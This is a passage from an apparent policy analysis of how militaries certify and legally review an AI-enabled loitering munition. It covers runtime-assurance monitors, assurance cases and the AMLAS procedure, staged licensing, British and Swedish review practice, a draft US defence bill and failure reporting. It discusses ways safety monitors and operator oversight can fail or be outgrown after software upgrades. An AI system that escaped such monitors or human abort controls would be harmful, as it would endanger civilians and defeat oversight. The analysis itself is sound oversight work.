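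ASTM says its design allows engineers to upgrade the complex software after certification with minimal changes to the approval. For example, The Air Current reports that the X-62A aircraft received hardware and software upgrades in 2022 so that it could run machine-learning models, but its system of "safety trips" stayed the same. That system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits.

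*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. It assumes a safety case whose probability of failure is at most η for every action-proposing system in a defined class. The same bound applies to an upgraded controller if it still belongs to that class. If engineers retrained the recognition model in Version 4, reviewers could keep their conclusions about area and search time, but they would need new tests of the model.

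An unchanged monitor may also fail on more flights if new software approaches limits more often. Suppose the monitor fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the old software approached a limit on one flight in 100 and the new software did so on one in five, the monitor's failures would rise from one flight in 100,000 to one in 5,000. Reviewers should therefore compare how often the monitor intervenes with each version, even when no flight has broken a limit.

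Other upgrades make the monitor obsolete. If a new motor raises the munition's speed from 30 to 40 metres per second, its turning radius grows from 92 to 163 metres and the margin at the boundary must grow from 172 to 253 metres. A monitor with the old margin would switch too late. An upgrade might also add an action that the monitor does not check, such as sending a target's coordinates to an artillery battery. The munition could stay within all its own limits while the artillery fired outside the approved area. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a related problem in simulation. When a vehicle's high-level commands were faulty, physical safety checks alone did not keep it within the rules of its mission.

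The move from Version 3 to Version 4 removes the monitor's best check on the target. In Version 3, the monitor can refuse to arm the warhead unless the operator has approved that vehicle. The approval comes from a person, so it is at least partly independent of the recognition model. Version 4 has no operator approval, so the monitor has to use the model's own label instead. Reviewers would have to treat the monitor as new, even if its code for the area and time limits stayed the same.

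## Assembling the evidence and granting a limited approval

The official deciding whether to approve Version 4 of the loitering munition receives test tables, proofs, operator trials and monitor logs, each based on different assumptions. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Writing one for Version 4 shows that the army can justify only a much narrower use than it wanted. The munition's figures below are illustrative.

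### Claims, evidence and gaps

The case starts with one broad claim, such as "Commanders can lawfully use Version 4 against two models of tank in the approved desert area". Engineers and lawyers keep dividing it into smaller claims until a test, a proof or a legal opinion can support each one directly. The entry for the area limit might read as follows.

- Claim: the munition never endangers anyone outside the approved area.
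- Argument: the decision software starts an attack only at least 260 metres inside the boundary, and a separate monitor keeps the warhead safe otherwise.
- Evidence: a proof about the decision software, measured position errors from range flights, and monitor tests with false satellite signals.
- Assumptions: the position error is at most 50 metres, and the other figures behind the 260-metre margin still hold.
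- Known gap: nobody has flown the munition against the enemy's newest jammer.

Setting out every claim this way reveals assumptions that several of them share. The proof, the monitor's margin, and the belief that the munition is searching the same ground that reconnaissance aircraft photographed all depend on the 50-metre figure. If jamming makes that figure wrong, all three fail together, so it would be a mistake to count them as independent safeguards.

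Confidence also weakens as claims are combined. Suppose the broad claim needs four smaller ones to be true, and the method used to support each has a 5 per cent chance of accepting a false claim. If all four were false, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one could reach 20 per cent. A reviewer who wants 95 per cent confidence in the whole case therefore needs more than 95 per cent in its parts.

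A tidy safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, after some 30 years of flying, and had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open. Some of the danger came from old modifications, including the air-to-air refuelling equipment. A reviewer of Version 4 should probably read the list of known gaps first.

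### AMLAS, a procedure for the recognition model

The recognition model needs the most careful part of the case because nobody can prove that its labels are correct. In 2021 Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a procedure for such components. It mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after release, as Version 4's does. At each of its six stages, engineers fill in a template argument, so they build the case as they develop the model.

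| AMLAS stage | What engineers would do for Version 4 |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Work out what the model must contribute to the rule "attack only approved tanks" |
| 2. Requirements | Set a false-target limit for each type of civilian vehicle, a minimum share of tanks to detect, and the light and weather in which both apply |
| 3. Data | Specify the images needed, then keep separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification |
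| 4. Learning | Train the model, record the design choices and test it internally |
| 5. Verification | Test the finished model on images that its developers have not used |
| 6. Deployment | Run it on the munition's own computer and check how the rest of the system handles its errors |

Stage 3 is a check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the earlier case of tanks disguised with tyres, the engineers would collect pictures of scrap lorries and silage heaps before training the model on the disguised tanks. If verification later showed that the model still mistook scrap lorries for tanks, they would return to the data or the requirements and repeat the stages that followed.

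AMLAS is good at exposing a missing link between a test result and the requirement it should support. It cannot establish that the list of vehicle types is complete, and an enemy may invent a disguise that nobody listed. It also starts from the whole system's safety requirements. The York guidance uses the example of a self-driving car detecting pedestrians, where any harm to a pedestrian is plainly a failure. A munition is built to cause harm, so lawyers have to define which harm counts as failure before stage 1 can begin.

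### Rebuilding Version 3's case for Version 4

Version 3 already has an assurance case, and much of its evidence comes from the same airframe, camera and warhead. The programme office will want to reuse that evidence, but whether it can be reused needs to be decided separately for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence from Version 3 | Status for Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The warhead's effects match those reviewed | Measurements of blast and fragments | Survives |
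| The munition attacks only within the approved area and time | Position measurements, proof, monitor tests | Measurements survive; engineers redo the proof and monitor tests |
| An operator judges each vehicle before an attack | Operator trials | Withdrawn, because it is no longer true |
| The software picks out only approved tanks | Labelled images and false proposals | Argued again; trials by vehicle type missing |
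| An operator can stop an attack | Trials of approving and rejecting proposals | Argued again; trials of aborting a dive missing |
| The commander can judge in advance whether the attacks would be lawful | None, since the operator judged each one | New; all the evidence missing |

The withdrawn claim had supported much of the rest of the tree. With it deleted, the recognition model's error rate is directly beneath the claim about distinction.

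The earlier test report covered four combinations of sun and haze, and only the two with a high sun met the limit of 1 per cent. These results are also too weak for the army to approve those two conditions and exclude the others. Keeping whichever conditions pass gives software that breaks the limit several chances to pass by luck. To hold that risk to 5 per cent across the four, each condition would need 435 trials without an error. The two high-sun conditions had one error in 473 trials and none in 299.

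Testers therefore need a new trial, planned in advance for a single condition, high sun and clear air. The system must pass with each type of civilian vehicle, so five types require 299 error-free encounters each, or 1,495 in total. At 20 encounters a day, this takes 75 days. Extending the approval to haze would require another 1,495 error-free encounters.

The army can't claim that operators will catch Version 4's misidentifications in time to abort until it has tested them on real dives with planted errors. In the Version 3 trial, operators who were fresh and had one munition to watch took a median of 14 seconds to decide on a proposal. In Version 4 they have at most eight seconds between the start of the dive and the last useful moment to press the button, and more than half of the decisions in the Version 3 trial took longer than that. The army may still be able to claim that operators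 can stop an attack when something obvious happens, such as a bus pulling up beside the tank, but it has to test that too.

For the last claim, testers could give commanders reconnaissance images and planning data for a series of areas, some of which break a condition of the operating envelope. For example, there might be a herder's tent near an area's boundary, or the photographs might be three hours old. The trial would measure how often commanders correctly refuse to launch. Lawyers could then ask those who did launch what harm they had expected and why they thought it acceptable. This would show whether commanders get enough information to judge proportionality, but it would not produce an error rate for those judgements.

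### What the approval would contain

Suppose the new recognition trial ends without an error, the abort trial shows that operators can react to obvious changes but catch few misidentifications, and commanders plan well when the images are recent. The case would then support an approval like this one.

| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 4.0, with one named build of the recognition model and the monitor |
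| Place | One mapped five-kilometre square of desert without buildings |
| Targets | Two listed models of tank, seen within 10 degrees of a tested camera angle |
| Light and weather | Sun at least 30 degrees above the horizon; clear air; visibility of at least 5 kilometres |
| Civilians | Nobody on foot; at least one listed tank for every civilian vehicle; only the five tested types of civilian vehicle |
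| Time | 20 minutes of searching, starting within an hour of the last reconnaissance |
| Supervision | One trained operator per munition; the munition abandons an attack if it loses the link and can still turn away |
| Number | Five launches, then none until people have examined the results |
| Commander | A named commander judges the lawfulness of every launch, including proportionality |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027, whether or not anything has gone wrong |

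The civilian ratio is stricter than in the earlier envelope, where about 5 per cent of attacks would hit civilian vehicles. At that rate, five launches that all end in an attack would carry about a 23 per cent chance of at least one such mistake. With one civilian vehicle per tank, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. The approval should state this figure so that the official who signs it knows the risk they are accepting.

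Several events should suspend the approval immediately:

- a strike on anything except a listed tank, or on a wreck that nobody can identify
- an attack after the munition has received an abort, or outside the approved area or time
- a measured position error above 50 metres
- a new enemy disguise, or a type of civilian vehicle that testers did not use
- any change to the named software, the operator's screen or the operator's duties
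- missing flight records.

A commander can suspend the approval, but only the authority that granted it should be able to restore it. The launcher can enforce the expiry date and the named build by blocking preparation after that date or with any other build. Returning to Version 3 after a suspension will often be sensible, but not always. If the cause is a new error in the recognition model, Version 3 will have the same error because it uses the same model, and its operators may not catch it either.

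Under this approval, the army loses much of what it wanted. Version 4 can't attack at dusk, hunt lorries or keep operating through jamming. It can strike a tank in the few seconds before the tank drives under cover, which Version 3 may be too slow to do. The army might decide that this advantage isn't worth 75 days of trials, and the assurance case would have helped it reach that decision before fielding the weapon.

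Pump Court Chambers, a set of British barristers, expects reviews of AI-enabled weapons to increasingly set conditions for lawful use instead of simply approving or rejecting the weapon. It describes the review as a series of gates that keep pace with the developer's releases.

### Earning a wider licence

An authority could approve a weapon in stages instead of approving it once for everything it will do. The Institute for Defense Analyses proposed such a scheme in 2016 in work for the Air Force Research Laboratory. Tate and colleagues call it evidence-based licensure. Like a learner driver, a system starts with narrow permissions and is given wider ones as evidence accumulates.

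Formal proofs are useful in this scheme because the preconditions they depend on translate readily into restrictions on the mission or the surroundings. If the proof about Version 4's area assumes a position error of at most 50 metres, the licence covers only places where navigation is that accurate. Tate and colleagues also point out that several licensing authorities can examine the same proof independently. For systems that keep learning, they call for continuous certification.

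For Version 4, the approval above could be the first licence. A second might add slight haze, a third might let the munition keep attacking for five minutes after losing its link over empty desert, and a fourth might add military lorries. Each would need its own trials and legal review.

A single approval for all four uses would require evidence for all of them before the army could use the weapon at all. That would delay the easy cases, and a programme office that had waited four years would press hard for a broad approval. Staged permission lets the army use the weapon early where the evidence is good. It also produces information that no test range can supply, such as how often the enemy's jammers cut the link. Staged permission works best when instruments can enforce the limits and people can check the results of each attack.

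A person who has driven for a year in daylight has learned something useful about driving at night, but Version 4 learns nothing from its flights. Suppose it passes 500 civilian vehicles in high sun and clear air without attacking any, and people later confirm what each one was. This supports an error rate below about 0.6 per cent in those conditions. It gives almost no evidence about dusk, because nobody has shown the model the harder images. Evidence therefore accumulates fastest in the conditions the licence already covers, although the army needs it more for conditions outside the licence.

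Granting permission in stages can favor gradual expansion of a system's autonomy, because a refused request can be resubmitted the next month, while an army rarely withdraws a permission it has granted. Repeated requests also give an unsafe extension more chances to pass a trial by luck.

Some rules would reduce this drift. Every widening should require evidence from trials in the new conditions, not a clean record in the old ones. Reviewers should compare each new licence with the first one as well as the previous one. The authority could also set an outer limit at the start, for example that no licence will ever cover a town, and allow only a completely new review to change it. Finally, every licence should expire, so that the weapon's permitted use narrows unless the authority decides to renew it.

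### British and Swedish practice

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules for military AI in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. JSP 936 turns the ministry's five ethical principles for AI into duties for the people who plan, build, buy and use such systems. The principles are human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Senior officers for responsible AI oversee compliance in the ministry's main organisations. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their work, and more senior people decide on the riskier projects.

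JSP 936 applies to all military AI, from logistics software to weapons, so it sets no error rate for something like Version 4. The Article 36 review remains a separate legal duty. British safety standards have long required a safety case for military equipment, so British engineers and officials have more practice with structured arguments than many of those elsewhere. That experience doesn't guarantee a safe system, since the Nimrod also had a safety case. JSP 936 is most useful for making particular people answerable for a decision throughout a system's life, not only when it is bought.

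Sweden organises the legal review differently. Since 1974, a standing delegation with legal, military, medical and technical expertise has examined arms projects there. When it finds a problem, it can urge the submitting authority to change the weapon's design or restrict its use. For Version 4, this arrangement would let the lawyer, who might otherwise see only a summary, work directly with someone who understands test statistics. A committee that includes people from outside the programme is also harder for one programme office to pressure, although all its members still serve the state that wants the weapon.

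### The American defence bill for 2027

Congress may soon write some of these requirements into law. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 with a section on autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that the committee sent it to the full Senate by 18 votes to nine. The House passed its own bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber had released its own version that day. The bill was not yet law, and the committee's announcement did not mention the autonomous weapons provisions, so the June wording may not survive.

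According to Arms Control Today, the June draft listed requirements meant to define the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. For Version 4, the last requirement would mean storing the images and scores that led to each attack, which investigators would need anyway.

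The draft largely followed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would give DOT&E the added duty of checking autonomous weapons, whichever route the services use to buy them. If the office had enough people, it could then oversee the fast-track weapons that now escape its oversight. The bill would also require yearly reports to Congress until 2037.

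Its rules on how long an approval lasts are less suited to a weapon that changes in steps. Each verification would be valid for three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant". An army that released an update every three weeks would produce 52 versions in that time. Even if each version were very similar to the one before, the last might be quite unlike the first. The clause refers to variants of a system that has itself been through verification, which suggests comparing every version with that system. A programme office could still argue that a variant treated as verified can serve as the baseline for the next, though one added sentence could rule this out.

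Two other clauses in the bill would matter in wartime. One would let the under secretary for research and engineering temporarily waive the updated legal review for longer than a year when a weapon is deployed in a conflict, which is when a mistaken approval would do the most harm. The other would exempt a weapon that no operator continuously monitors if the Defense Secretary, after a review, found it safer and more reliable than verified alternatives under continuous supervision. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and the exemption would stand if none objected within 30 days. The comparison is sensible, and stricter than asking only whether the weapon outperforms an unaided soldier. But 30 days is a short time for a committee's staff to find a flaw in a set of trials.

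### Recording failures and near misses

The June draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could be very useful for weapons that change in steps, because a single unit rarely sees enough errors to recognise a pattern. Three brigades might each record one dive at a water tanker and attribute it to bad luck. An analyst with all three reports would see that the incidents shared a vehicle type, a software build and perhaps the same angle of the sun.

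Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters. If Version 3's operators reject four false proposals in five, counting all false proposals would reveal a rise in the model's error rate about five times as fast as counting only destroyed civilian vehicles. But crews may consider rejections routine and never report them, so the weapon's software should log every rejection automatically.

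A useful record would contain the version, the images, the state of the link, the monitor's actions and what people later found on the ground. It would also need the numbers of flights and of civilian vehicles seen, since ten incidents in 100 flights and ten in 100,000 call for different responses. Unexplained incidents should stay in the count. Commanders would report less if the repository affected their careers, so accident reporting should probably be separate from discipline, except where someone may have committed a crime.

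In its December text, the US House of Representatives proposes a repository for test and evaluation. Such a repository would not necessarily receive field records. Combining test and field records would let analysts check whether a model's errors in the field match those in its trials.

### Advisers inside the companies

Most of the evidence in an assurance case comes from the company that built the weapon. Pump Court Chambers tells developers that state reviewers can't do their job without them, and that a developer who organises the evidence well in practice determines how fast the review goes. It recommends change logs that show a state exactly what differs between releases, and systems designed to routinely record what they do. It presents this as a competitive advantage, since a well-documented weapon should reach its customer sooner.

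Wood and Hamilton would go further and have the United States and other NATO members place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, where they would give advice at the company's discretion. Review would then take place during development instead of after it. They expect this to speed up the legal review, the senior policy approval and testing, which all draw on the same evidence. They say it would add neither oversight nor overhead, but they don't present it as a complete answer.

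The proposal would help most with decisions that are much easier to change early than late. An adviser who joined the Version 4 team at the data stage could ask for pictures of water tankers before the model was trained. An operational adviser might point out that no commander at the front can measure visibility to the nearest kilometre. Discovering either problem at the final review could cause months of delay.

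Advisers may lose their independence. An adviser who has spent two years helping to shape a design will find it hard to conclude that it is unlawful, and colleagues may find it hard to overrule a friend. The adviser may also hope for a job at the company. Because the company decides when to ask for advice, it can ask less often if it has something to hide. An adviser who sees a bad test result might be unable to report it without breaking the firm's trust, and engineers will soon stop talking to an adviser who reports everything.

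Advisers could help build a case but take no part in approving it, which would keep most of the benefit of having them. The file could record what they advised and whether the firm followed it. The final reviewers would need test data that neither the firm nor the adviser had seen. Anyone placed in a firm should also have a clear duty to report a suspected danger to civilians, and the firm would accept this as a condition of joining. Some firms might then decline an adviser. This would slow the army down somewhat but would not reduce protection, because those firms would still have to pass the same review.

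### Secret reviews by the weapon's owner

Even with a well-built case, the state is still judging its own weapon. Critics of national reviews object that few states carry them out, that those which do rarely publish the results, and that the ministry that wants the weapon also decides whether it is lawful. Jevglevskaja's count of about twenty states supports the first objection. It is roughly double the ICRC's 2006 count, but only about one in nine of the states parties to Additional Protocol I. The true figure may be higher, since some states may review weapons without announcing it, but reviews that people outside the government cannot confirm do not reassure them.

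States have good reason to keep approvals secret, because an enemy who read Version 4's would learn that the weapon can't attack after late afternoon or from an untested angle. The review procedure is far less sensitive, so states can publish who conducts reviews, what evidence they require, what triggers a new review and whether a negative opinion is binding. Britain, Sweden and others have described their procedures openly, and the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper on review mechanisms to the UN expert group in 2017. A small country that has never reviewed a weapon could copy such a procedure and adapt its questions without seeing anyone's test results.

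Sharing practice is therefore a good response to the complaint that few states conduct reviews, and a partial response to the complaint about secrecy. It does little about the problem of a state judging its own weapon, because a state can publish an excellent procedure and then ignore it. Domestic oversight can do more, because auditors and legislators with security clearance can read the case itself, including its list of gaps, and compare it with incident reports. Courts may also become involved. Pump Court Chambers notes that courts in several jurisdictions have been willing to question companies and their directors about what they supplied and what they knew.

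Such oversight depends on the country. A government with weak courts and a compliant parliament can approve whatever it likes, and its neighbours will have no way to check. Legislators who do have access can be useful without understanding neural networks. They could ask the army for the first and latest approvals of Version 4, and for the trial that justified each difference between them.
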